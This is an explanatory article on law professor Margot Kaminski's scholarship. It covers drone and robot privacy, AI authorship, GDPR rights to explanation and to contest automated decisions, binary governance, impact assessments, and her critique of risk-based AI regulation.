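# Margot Kaminski on the Risk-Based Regulation of AI and Its Limits

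## Kaminski's career and early work on how law defines a technology, to 2017

Margot Kaminski is a professor at the University of Colorado Law School who writes about privacy, free speech and the law of artificial intelligence. In most of this work, she examines what changes when lawmakers treat the harm an AI system does as a risk to manage instead of a wrong done to a particular person.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, her 2023 article criticizing the risk-based approach, Kaminski described a recruiting program that Amazon built in 2014. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, with most of the successful ones from men, and found in 2015 that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon decided not to use it. If another company did use such a program, the program could reject a qualified woman.

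A job applicant screened by software could sue for discrimination. A lawsuit is ex post law because it comes after the harm. It concerns one applicant and one employer, and she may get compensation if she wins. Legislators could instead require the company to test the software before anyone applies, bring in outside auditors and write an impact assessment, which documents a system's likely harms and the steps taken to reduce them. These duties are ex ante law because they apply before the harm. They are also risk regulation, which is law for measuring and reducing possible harm across a whole system or population, usually on the assumption that people will keep using the technology. Legislators can also give the applicant individual rights to know that software screened her, get an explanation, correct an error, contest the result or have a human review it. The EU's General Data Protection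 Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, combines such rights with duties on companies to manage risk.

The risk view has advantages here. Bad training data affects every applicant, so one repair can help all of them, and nobody has to prove in court whether the employer or the software vendor was at fault. But the repair does nothing for the woman already turned away. The risk view treats her as part of an error rate, and it tends to leave out whether a company should screen people this way at all. American regulators have mixed the two views. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned that software could unlawfully screen out disabled applicants who were able to do the job with reasonable accommodation. The same guidance suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had designed the tool with disabled people in mind. Kaminski pointed out that the warning concerns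 a wrong to a person, while the suggestion is risk mitigation.

### Career

University of Colorado Law School's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law* (2025) traces Kaminski's interest in technology law to her first job, at a New York literary agency that was writing contracts with something like e-books in mind. At Yale Law School her interest shifted from copyright to privacy, partly because copyright owners were pressing telecommunications companies to monitor their customers' downloads for piracy. After graduating in 2010 and clerking for a federal appeals judge in Alaska, she ran Yale's Information Society Project, a research centre on law and technology, from 2011 to 2014. She then spent three years at Ohio State University before moving to Colorado in 2017. There she now holds the Moses Lasky chair and directs the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the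 law school's centre for law, technology and entrepreneurship.

Kaminski turned to AI partly through an accident of timing. In 2018 she went to the Netherlands and Italy on a Fulbright-Schuman grant to study what Silicon Flatirons' *Margot Kaminski* calls "sensor privacy", planning to write a series of papers on drones. The EU was then overhauling its data protection law, and she told the University of Colorado Law School that she came away with "a deep set of questions around regulating autonomous systems and artificial intelligence". She spent a sabbatical in 2023–24 studying the EU AI Act, on another Fulbright-Schuman grant and as a Fernand Braudel fellow at the European University Institute. She has also sat on Colorado's task forces on facial recognition and on the state's own AI Act, so she has advised on some of the law she analyses.

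The scholarly communities around two conferences, We Robot and the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, matter for Kaminski's early work. We Robot brings lawyers and roboticists together, and she served on its programme committee from 2015 to 2020, according to her curriculum vitae (University of Colorado Law School, *Margot E. Kaminski*). The Privacy Law Scholars Conference gave her its junior scholar award in 2016, and she later helped to choose its programme. In spring 2014 she taught a Yale course on AI and robotics law with Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar whose ideas she has used ever since.

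### Drones and home robots

Drones were the first of these machines that Kaminski wrote about at length. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2022), which builds on a 2015 article, gives her fullest explanation of why a flying camera should need new law when ordinary cameras are everywhere. She argues that people put up with ordinary photography because they can resist it without relying on law. They can hear a shutter or see a flash, glare at the photographer, or put up a fence. A drone separates the photographer from the person photographed, so glaring no longer works, and it can fly over the fence. Helicopters can do that too, but few people can charter one. Drones are cheap enough to make aerial filming pervasive, and Kaminski argues that a large enough change in degree becomes a change in kind.

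In *Drone Federalism* (2013), Kaminski argued for leaving the privacy rules on civilian drones largely to the states. A limit on filming from the air protects the people below, but it also restricts information gathering, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution may protect. It was unclear where courts would draw the line. State laws would let lawmakers try several balances between privacy and free speech at once, whereas a mistaken federal rule would bind the whole country. Kaminski took both interests seriously. The curriculum vitae from the University of Colorado Law School lists a 2014 article in Slate urging states not to wait for the courts before limiting drone surveillance, another that year on the free speech problems of regulating drones, and a 2016 court brief defending a right to record police officers in public. The argument for state experiments is strongest while the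 constitutional question remains open. The drawbacks are that operators who cross state lines face several sets of rules, and people in states that pass no laws get no protection.

Kaminski (2015) took a similar position on robots in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, a review of an article by the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog. The article favoured the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, as the regulator of robots. Kaminski praised it as a guide to what the agency could do, but thought that robots would need many regulators and that naming a "best" one might discourage regulators from cooperating.

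Home robots bring the camera problem indoors, on a machine that the owner has chosen to have there. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) is written for both regulators and engineers. Two of the co-authors, William Smart and Cindy Grimm, were We Robot regulars known for demonstrating how little robots can do. The paper starts from the prediction that home robots "will cause privacy harms" and reviews technical ways to reduce those harms, including ways for a robot to "avert" its eyes, because, the co-authors argued, robots can provide useful services only if consumers trust them. This is sensible advice to an engineer, but it is also very close to the risk approach that Kaminski later criticised, since it takes the robot's arrival in the home as given and looks for ways to make it less harmful.

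### AI authors

In *Authorship, Disrupted*, Kaminski (2017) used machines that write as the case for a more general theory. She asked whether American copyright and free speech law had room for works with no human author. Her examples, which look modest now, were images from Google's DeepDream, the premise of a West End musical, and music by a program called Iamus that the London Symphony Orchestra performed in 2012. Authorship of many such works is fairly easy for lawyers to settle. An artist who uses DeepDream as a tool is the author, and programmers who contribute enough might be co-authors. The difficult cases involve what legal scholars call emergence, output that neither the programmer nor the user could have predicted.

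Kaminski argued that American copyright law had moved away from the romantic picture of the author as a solitary human genius long before computers could write. That picture makes copyright look like the field an AI author would upset most, since the Constitution lets Congress grant rights to "Authors". But the main justification for American copyright is utilitarian. The law rewards new works because the public benefits from them, and a reader may benefit as much from a machine's work as from a person's. Copyright systems built on the author's personality have less room for AI authors. American law also requires a work to be original, but the Supreme Court asks only for a "modicum of creativity", and judges are supposed to set aside their views on artistic merit. Kaminski drew on the legal scholar Oren Bracha's history of how publishers and advertisers, wanting protection for unremarkable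 work, pushed courts towards this low bar. The rule on works made for hire even treats a corporation as the author of what its employees produce. Annemarie Bridy, another legal scholar, had proposed amending that rule to cover computer-generated works, so that the law would need only small changes to accommodate AI authors.

Free speech law has room for works written by algorithms because the First Amendment restrains Congress and does not say who must be speaking. Its leading theories value speech largely for what it gives an audience, whether ideas to weigh or information to vote on. The obvious obstacle is *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a man who taped a peace symbol to an upside-down flag intended to convey a particular message. A program may have no intent. Kaminski replied that courts use this test to separate expressive acts from ordinary conduct,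 never to separate one novel from another. A government that censors a political novel written by an algorithm deprives readers just as it would by censoring Tolstoy. In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, a companion article from the same year, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski wrote of a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment law.

Copyright and First Amendment law can still give opposite answers about the same words. The First Amendment protects a three-word slogan against the military draft as political speech, but copyright does not cover it, because short phrases are building blocks that no one should own. Both answers hold whether a person or a program wrote the slogan. For Kaminski, this showed that the answers depended mainly on the purposes of each body of law and little on the technology.

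A later ruling went against the copyright half of the essay. Kaminski's main claim was that copyright had room for AI authors, but on March 18, 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* describes the decision as a landmark. Kaminski had acknowledged that courts might be reluctant to name a non-human as author, and that the real disruption might come then. The court relied on the statute, which she had discussed much more briefly than the theory of copyright or the originality rule.

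The free speech half is still in dispute. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, focuses on the speaker and argues that there is no protected speech without a communication from someone the First Amendment protects, though rules on AI as a tool for human speech would still face a weaker form of review. Kaminski focuses on the audience. They differ on whether the First Amendment protects the act of speaking or people's access to what a person or machine has produced. On the second view, a program's lack of intent matters little. Courts have not settled the question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that copyright law has spent nearly a decade working out an answer on machine authorship, while First Amendment law has none.

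### Legal construction

Kaminski drew the method of legal construction from this comparison. It opposes a familiar story in which technology arrives from outside and disrupts the law, with Napster upending copyright and Uber upending employment law, while legislators try to catch up. Lawyers call this lag in legislation the pacing problem. However, *Catoptromancy*, a net.wars report from a We Robot workshop, found the lawyers moving ahead while the robots lagged.

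Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law, offered a more careful version of the story by looking for the "essential qualities" that make a technology disruptive. Robots have bodies, so their failures cause physical crashes as well as virtual ones, which strains accident law. Kaminski accepted this observation but argued that a robot's body is legally awkward in the United States because American law had already limited liability for harms caused by information. Without those limits, the body would be much less of a problem. In her terms, the law "constructs" a technology, or builds its meaning, by sorting it into categories and giving those categories consequences. The term comes from Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, who adapted it from sociologists' work on the social construction of technology.

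Under this method, a lawyer first asks which existing legal category a technology falls into, such as whether search engines are more like newspaper editors, whom the First Amendment protects strongly, or telephone carriers, which get less protection. If the categories fit badly, the lawyer asks whether a small change in doctrine would solve the problem. If that fails too, the lawyer asks what the body of law is for. The search engine question arises only because American law treats editors and carriers differently.

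Stated this strongly, the method risks giving technology no influence at all, which cannot be right. The 2022 article on the law's imagined scene accounts for that influence with two ideas. The first, from Balkin and Reva Siegel, is that every legal principle comes with an "imagined regulatory scene", a typical situation that people have in mind when they apply it. The second, from Joel Reidenberg, an early scholar of internet law, is that technical design also regulates behaviour. For example, a web browser that records what its user reads has set a privacy rule without any legislature. A new technology can therefore upset the balance of forces inside the imagined scene even if the law does not change.

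Kaminski takes a historical example from the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy. Before cheap cameras and gossip newspapers, spreading someone's likeness took skill and brought little profit, and neighbours could shun a gossip, so privacy needed little help from law. Once cameras and newspapers removed those barriers, Warren and Brandeis wanted new law to restore the old balance, much as Kaminski did with drones.

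Kaminski raised the main objections herself. Arguments of this form are conservative because they tend to rest on an imagined golden age before the technology, and they can stop social habits from adapting to it. Opponents can also ask why drones should face a rule that helicopters never did. And two people may start from different scenes and so disagree about what "restoring the balance" means. She conceded that the argument does not point in any one regulatory direction. This is a limit of the whole method, which is better at showing that a legal choice exists than at showing which choice to make.

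Kaminski and Jones (2024) later tried to turn the method into advice in *Constructing AI Speech*. They examined systems such as ChatGPT, which produce convincing human speech at scale, and argued that whether these systems "disrupt" the law is the wrong question. They compared four legal constructions of AI, including First Amendment law. A program's lack of human intent is a puzzle in First Amendment law, as the *Spence* test showed, but they found that it causes no trouble in the other three. They recommended starting with the values at stake and then choosing the legal frame, an approach they call "values-driven rather than technology-driven".

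For the rejected job applicant, that means lawmakers must first decide whether what matters is fewer errors across all applicants, her own standing to object, or both. The software's features do not determine the answer, but lawmakers are not wholly free to choose. If the Supreme Court held that AI output is fully protected speech, a legislature could not avoid the ruling by calling that output a product.

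## Rights to explanation and contest in European data protection law, 2018 to 2021

EU legislators had already included both individual rights and duties on companies in the GDPR. Much of Kaminski's work after her 2018 stay in Europe concerns how the two depend on each other.

A refused loan shows what each half can do. Suppose a bank's software turns a man down partly because his file wrongly includes a default by someone else with the same name, and partly because the software marks down everyone in his postcode.

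Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Kaminski (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making*, a set of slides for California's privacy regulator, reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must provide "suitable measures" to protect the person, including at least the right to have a human step in, to express a view and to contest the decision.

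Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a company to disclose that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this around the time the company obtains the data, while Article 15 lets the person ask for it later. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, repeats the safeguards from Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". No article contains those words, so lawyers disagreed about whether a borrower could demand to know why a bank had refused him a loan.

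### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before the GDPR took effect, researchers, journalists and public bodies were saying that it created a right to explanation. In *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this was a misreading, and that the GDPR required only a general explanation of how a system works, not an explanation of each decision. A bank could give the general explanation by telling every applicant in advance that it considers income, past defaults and address. Only after refusing a particular applicant could it explain how much a past default counted against him.

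Wachter and colleagues relied partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament's 2013 draft put a right to an explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed putting it in a recital in the preamble instead, and the final law followed the Council. The EU's Court of Justice had held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. Wachter and colleagues found Article 22's list of minimum safeguards clear, so they saw no need for the recital to interpret it. They also thought it unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that legislators had never plainly written down.

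Articles 13 and 14 could not require a company to explain a specific decision, because they apply before the decision is made. Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues to rule out, because someone refused a loan can invoke it after the refusal. They argued that Article 15 uses the same words as the other two, and that its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects. Most member states had also read the similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection directive as covering only the general workings of a system. German legislators had enacted a separate right to have a decision explained, which would have been unnecessary if the right of access already covered it. Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter, and that a court might one day find a right to explanation.

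In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) thought other scholars gave the GDPR's preamble too little weight. Article 22 requires "suitable" measures and lists three as a minimum, so a company still has to work out what else would be suitable. Recital 71 sets this out, and the Court of Justice allows recitals to be used to interpret the law in this way.

Next she turned to the guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's national data protection authorities had jointly adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Guidelines do not bind a court, but the authorities that wrote them also investigate and fine companies, so ignoring them is risky. Finally, she argued from purpose. Nobody disputed that Article 22 gives the borrower a binding right to contest the refusal, and he can hardly do that without knowing the reasons for it.

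The argument from purpose is the strongest of these. The argument from the guidelines is better evidence of what regulators will do than of what the law means, because regulators can misread a statute. The drafting history counts against Kaminski, because the legislators had a binding version before them and did not adopt it. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, avoided much of this difficulty by relying on Articles 13 to 15, arguing that a right to meaningful information about a decision's logic is already a right to explanation, whatever it is called.

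Kaminski also thought the quarrel had distracted Americans from the rest of the GDPR, which includes audits, impact assessments and duties to prevent discrimination. She and Meg Leta Jones wrote *An American's Guide to the GDPR* to correct such misunderstandings.

Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that even if the right to explanation existed, it would be a poor remedy for much of the harm that algorithms do. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation gives people a false sense of control over a system. They had more hope for the GDPR's other tools, such as its requirement to build data protection into a system's design. The borrower's case supports them in part. An explanation could reveal that the bank counted a default against him, and he would know that the default was not his. It could also list his postcode as a factor, but it would not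 show how many of his neighbours the bank had refused.

Kaminski reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, in August 2018. She recommended it to American scholars and agreed that the other tools mattered, but she thought it dismissed individual transparency almost offhandedly. She argued that impact assessments and company codes of conduct also need outside scrutiny, or the companies may capture the system meant to regulate them. However, she accepted that people might not use their rights.

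### The Court of Justice's answer in 2025

Some national judges reached Kaminski's conclusion before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the point for the whole EU on February 27, 2025, in a case about a phone contract. Mostowy (2022) cites a March 2021 ruling in which an Amsterdam court required the ride-hailing company Ola, under Article 15 of the GDPR, to explain the logic of an automated decision.

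An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the company gave her nothing more. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal apparently showed the opposite. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

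In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, though it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the bank might say that it would have approved the man without the default.

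A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides case by case how much the person requesting it may see. Austrian law had generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

The ruling supports Kaminski's conclusion and her argument from purpose. According to the judges, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. They cited Recital 71 and relied on the regulators' guidelines when deciding what form an explanation should take. But they found the right in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had, whereas Kaminski had put more weight on the safeguards in Article 22. The ruling contradicts the central claim of Wachter and colleagues. It is consistent with their account of recitals, because the judges used Recital 71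 to interpret an article and did not treat it as a rule. Wachter and colleagues were also right that the law does not require a company to publish its algorithm and that trade secrets can limit what a person learns.

The right still covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU had interpreted that limit generously in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit agency. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency is therefore subject to the rules even if the lender issues the refusal. The Dutch data protection authority has since drafted guidance that requires both kinds of explanation distinguished by Wachter and colleagues. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*,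 a general explanation must always be available, and a person can ask for a specific one.

None of this answers Edwards and Veale, and complex models add a technical problem. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, points out that a bank can trace a refusal step by step through a simple decision tree, but can only approximate a more complex model's reasoning after the fact. Douglas considers such approximations too unreliable to be a basis for overturning unfair decisions. They also fit poorly with a duty to explain the procedure the company "actually applied".

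### Binary governance

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) explained why she wanted to keep individual rights even though they miss so much. She identified three kinds of concern behind calls to regulate algorithms. Instrumental concerns are about results, mainly error and bias, such as the mistaken default and any racial discrimination that the postcode rule produces.

Dignitary concerns are about treating a person as an object. A bank that judges someone from a secret profile has built a version of him without his involvement, and *Binary Governance* treats this as a threat to his personhood. The objection would hold even if every entry in the profile were correct. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasons for a decision are legitimate. A postcode may predict defaults well, but people may still think it wrong to refuse a man a loan because of where he lives.

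Better testing can reduce errors, but it doesn't give the borrower a reason for the decision or a chance to be heard. Kaminski therefore argued that only individual rights can fully address concerns about dignity and justification. These rights are much weaker against error and bias across a population, because each borrower sees only one decision and many will never ask about it. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find out whether the software treats one district or ethnic group worse, preferably before the bank starts using the software. Kaminski's solution, binary governance, pairs individual due process rights with oversight of the whole system.

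She had in mind collaborative oversight, in which government and companies share the work. The GDPR often states companies' duties vaguely. Companies fill in the details through internal assessments, codes of conduct and certification, while regulators issue guidance and can impose very large fines. This arrangement uses companies' knowledge of their own software, but it also lets them decide what counts as a harm and how much effort to spend on preventing it. Kaminski argued that it will fail unless the public and the people affected can hold it to account.

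Transparency therefore helps the borrower understand his refusal and also lets outsiders watch how the bank manages the risks of its own software. The GDPR gives outsiders few other ways to do this, so Kaminski thought individual rights could give the system some of the legitimacy it would otherwise lack. She also warned that the system's two halves would sometimes conflict.

Her claim that only individual rights can deal with justification is open to doubt. Legislators could decide in advance that postcode is an unacceptable reason for refusing credit, and that would protect people who never ask for an explanation. *No right to an explanation*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases people have no such right, not even one based on the idea that public decisions need reasons citizens can accept. The claim that individual rights help to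 police companies depends on someone collecting what individuals learn. Kaminski noted in her review of Edwards and Veale that the GDPR has no true class action and that many of its regulators are short of money and staff.

### Impact assessments and layered explanations

The GDPR already requires a document that could connect the two halves, the data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35, a company must complete one before any high-risk use of personal data, including automated decisions with significant effects. Impact assessments elsewhere have other origins and aims, but the GDPR's version is supposed to protect individual rights. To complete one, the bank has to work out how its lending software operates, and much of that is what the borrower wants to know.

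In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2020), Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a European scholar of data protection law, therefore urged companies to use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations". Their conference paper, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, describes layers that run from general information about an algorithm, through explanations about groups, to the legal justification of individual decisions. The bank would tell all applicants what data it uses, report how people in different districts fare, and tell the refused man why it considered his refusal lawful.

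The group layer is the most useful addition because its figures for the whole district could show him something his own explanation leaves out, that the bank was also using the postcode rule to turn away his neighbours. The co-authors call the process circular, so repeated complaints from one district could also prompt the bank to revise its assessment.

The GDPR does not require a company to publish its impact assessment, though regulators recommend releasing at least a summary. The company must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Kaminski called the missing elements "voices in, voices out" and considered them necessary for defining the harms. A bank working alone might note the postcode rule, call it an acceptable business risk and file the assessment away. She observed that several American bills did more to involve affected communities but lacked individual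 rights to an explanation or a challenge.

Kaminski and Malgieri called for a model assessment that companies could follow. Until the law requires publication, their proposal depends on companies volunteering information that may embarrass them. Even a very good assessment would do little for the man whose file wrongly records a default. It might show that the bank often confuses people with similar names and lead to better checks on future applicants, but he would still need someone to correct his file and reconsider his application.

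### The right to contest

Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took up that need in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Scholars had written a great deal about the right to explanation but very little about the right to contest, which Article 22 plainly grants. American proposals mostly left it out in favour of audits and impact assessments. By then Brazil had enacted a right to request review of automated decisions, and Canada's privacy commissioner had recommended a right to contest them.

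The co-authors argued from due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing before a decision seriously harms them. A hearing can reveal facts the decision-maker missed, such as the mix-up over the default, and it treats the person's account as something that matters. The rule of law has also long included a right to challenge important decisions. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds the government but generally not private banks, so legislators would have to create a right to challenge banks' decisions by statute.

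A right to contest automated decisions faces practical objections. A person may be unable to challenge software that nobody can explain. The employee who reviews the complaint may trust the machine too much. Hearings also cost money, and companies often automate to save it. Kaminski and Urban responded by looking at how existing laws handle disputes on a large scale. They sorted these laws into four archetypes based on two design choices. Legislators can set out the procedure in detailed rules or leave it to a broad standard. They can also provide only a procedure, or add a substantive right that helps determine who should win.

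| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |
| Detailed rules | US notice and takedown for online copyright | US disputes over credit card charges |

American copyright law spells out the steps by which a website removes material after receiving a complaint and the person who posted it can send a counter-notice. The law on credit card disputes also sets deadlines and defines the billing errors a customer can dispute. The right to be forgotten gives people a substantive claim when they ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, but search engines have had to work out much of the procedure themselves.

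Detailed rules are easier for customers to use and regulators to enforce. A broad standard can suit many kinds of decision, but it lets the company design the process for complaints against itself. The GDPR's right to contest is a broad standard with no substantive test of its own, which leaves the company wide discretion.

The borrower has a good chance of correcting the default. He can show that the debt is not his, use his separate GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected, and ask a person to reconsider the loan. The postcode rule is harder to challenge. He can object to it, but Article 22 does not say what would oblige the bank to change its decision, so he would need to rely on another law, such as a ban on discrimination. Lazcoz and de Hert, two legal scholars, call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". The 2025 ruling strengthened the explanation that comes before a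 challenge, but Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, notes that the requirements of the right to contest are still unsettled.

Even if he won, the bank could keep applying the postcode rule to everyone else. A later article by Kaminski and Malgieri, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, proposes treating affected groups as rights holders, including giving them a group right to contest an AI system. Under such a right, his neighbours could challenge the rule together.

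## The critique of risk regulation and of human oversight, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, most proposals from lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic included only the system-wide half of binary governance, without a right to have a decision explained or to challenge it. Kaminski examined the consequences of that choice in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, drafted in 2022 and published in 2023.

### Five instruments and one model

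Kaminski compared five laws, bills and guidelines, including the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. All five centre on some form of impact assessment.

| Instrument | Status in 2023 | Who assesses the risks | Bans and individual rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | The company, though regulators can inspect | Limits on fully automated decisions; rights to explanation and contest |
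| Draft EU AI Act | Draft law | Usually the company that makes the system | Bans on a few uses; no rights for people affected |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | Bill in the US Congress | The company, under rules from the Federal Trade Commission | Neither |
| Washington State's SB 5116 | State bill on government use of AI | The agency, with public comment and sign-off by the state's chief information officer | Bans on several uses; a right to contest |
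| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | The company | Neither |

Kaminski calls the common approach risk regulation "lite". Companies do most of the work themselves, and regulators check it later, if at all. Even the draft AI Act let makers certify their own systems in most of the high-risk cases that threatened fundamental rights, but required an outside body to inspect AI in products already under safety rules. She finds this odd in a law meant largely to protect human rights.

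The five converge only loosely, since three include bans and the Washington bill comes close to a licensing system. Three were also still proposals, so they are better evidence of which tools drafters chose than of how AI law worked in practice. But in *The Developing Law of AI*, a companion paper for the legal publication Lawfare, Kaminski (2023) also found much the same approach in Singapore's voluntary framework.

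There are good reasons to use risk regulation. Someone suing over an AI system has to prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when the system is opaque and even its programmers could not have predicted the output. Many harms are also spread thinly across many people or have yet to appear. Few people will sue over them, so companies have little reason to prevent them. Fixing a system before release, as with the hiring software, avoids many of these problems.

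Kaminski had made this case herself in *Binary Governance* and in her work with Malgieri on impact assessments. She still found the arguments "often quite convincing", but wrote that they, "including mine", generally ignored the consequences of treating harms as risks.

### A health-care algorithm

One of her examples is an algorithm that large American health systems and insurers used to flag people with serious health needs, so that doctors would consider enrolling them in programmes offering extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it was overlooking sick Black patients.

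The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients, because of unequal health care and other social factors. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were. According to Kaminski's account of the study, this cut the number of Black patients the algorithm identified for the programmes by more than half.

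A risk rule could fix this by requiring the developer to compare scores with actual illness in each racial group, then replace cost with a better measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended this kind of fix and did not call for abandoning the algorithm. Individual rights would have been a poor way to find the fault, because a patient, like the borrower, sees at most her own result.

But if the algorithm had passed over a Black woman the year before the repair, an impact assessment would not require anyone to tell her, reconsider her for the programme or compensate her if her illness got worse. To win a lawsuit, she might have to prove both that a corrected score would have got her a place and that the extra care would have kept her healthier. A right to notice and review would at least give her a chance to join the programme late.

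### Policy baggage

Risk regulation has a long history in fields such as environmental protection and drug safety. Kaminski argued that lawmakers who borrow its tools for AI also inherit its known problems, which she called policy baggage.

The most basic problem with risk regulation, in Kaminski's critique, is what the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls techno-correctionism. Regulators try to fix a technology so that people can use it, without first asking whether anyone should. Facial recognition is Kaminski's clearest example. Researchers found that systems trained on white male faces were notably bad at identifying Black women, and better data could reduce that error. But a more accurate system would also be better at following people through public places, and improving accuracy does not settle whether police should track people this way.

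The same example shows the trouble with harms that are hard to quantify. An agency can measure how often facial recognition names the wrong person, but it has no comparable measure for the effect of constant surveillance on public life, so it is likely to focus on the error rate. An early draft of NIST's framework said that developers could test accuracy and reliability by standard methods, but that matters such as privacy and bias "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". The draft AI Act nevertheless called for testing against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asked how anyone could do that for harm to dignity or autonomy.

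Numbers can also hide a policy choice. Wendy Wagner, a scholar of environmental law, calls this the "science charade". For example, regulators deciding how much of a carcinogen to allow in food had to apply results from animal studies to people. They settled on a factor of one hundred, which looks scientific but was largely a judgment about how cautious to be. AI developers make similar judgments when they choose a mathematical definition of fairness. In the health-care case, someone has to decide whether places should go to the sickest patients or to those whom extra care would help most. A developer can make that decision by choosing what the software predicts, and patients may never learn about it.

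Risk regulation also usually doesn't compensate people who are harmed, and in some fields it can prevent them from getting compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device blocked patients' claims under state law. None of the five AI instruments protects companies in this way, but Kaminski doubted that American liability law would reach many privacy and discrimination harms. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough for standing to sue.

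Without lawsuits, regulators lose a source of information. Kaminski cites research by Wagner on class actions in which lawyers, looking for evidence to win damages, uncovered facts that regulators had missed. Court decisions can also shape later rules. Regulators can try to replace this feedback by revising the rules with companies as both learn more, but that creates the risk of capture that Kaminski had raised in her review of Edwards and Veale.

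Some of these problems are easier to avoid than others. Any system of risk regulation will struggle to measure dignity, but legislators can add compensation or require outside inspection. Risk regulation also doesn't have to assume that a product will reach the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The critique is therefore strongest against the light version of risk regulation that lawmakers chose for AI. Kaminski did not want to abandon risk regulation, and thought the alternatives were often a poor fit too.

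### Four models and the missing tools

Kaminski traced some of the arguments over AI rules to people using the same words for different things. She identified four models of risk regulation:

- **Quantitative assessment** developed in US agencies between the 1960s and 1980s. Officials measure a hazard and usually weigh the costs of regulating it against the benefits.
- **Democratic oversight** follows the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies publish a statement of a project's likely effects before work begins, so that the public can respond.
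- **Allocation of enforcement by risk** spread from a 2005 British report by Philip Hampton. Regulators score companies or activities and concentrate inspections on the riskiest.
- **Enterprise risk management** is a company's own continuing effort to reduce its risks, including the risk of being sued.

An "impact assessment" of the health-care algorithm would differ across three of these. Under democratic oversight, the hospital would publish it before using the software, and patients could ask why the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need. The hospital might still go ahead unchanged, because the environmental law requires disclosure but does not dictate the decision. Under allocation by risk, the assessment works like a weak licence. The developer documents that its high-risk system meets the rules, and a regulator may check. Kaminski put the GDPR and the draft AI Act in this group. Under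 enterprise risk management, which NIST follows, staff would repeat the assessment while the software was in use, but patients might never see it.

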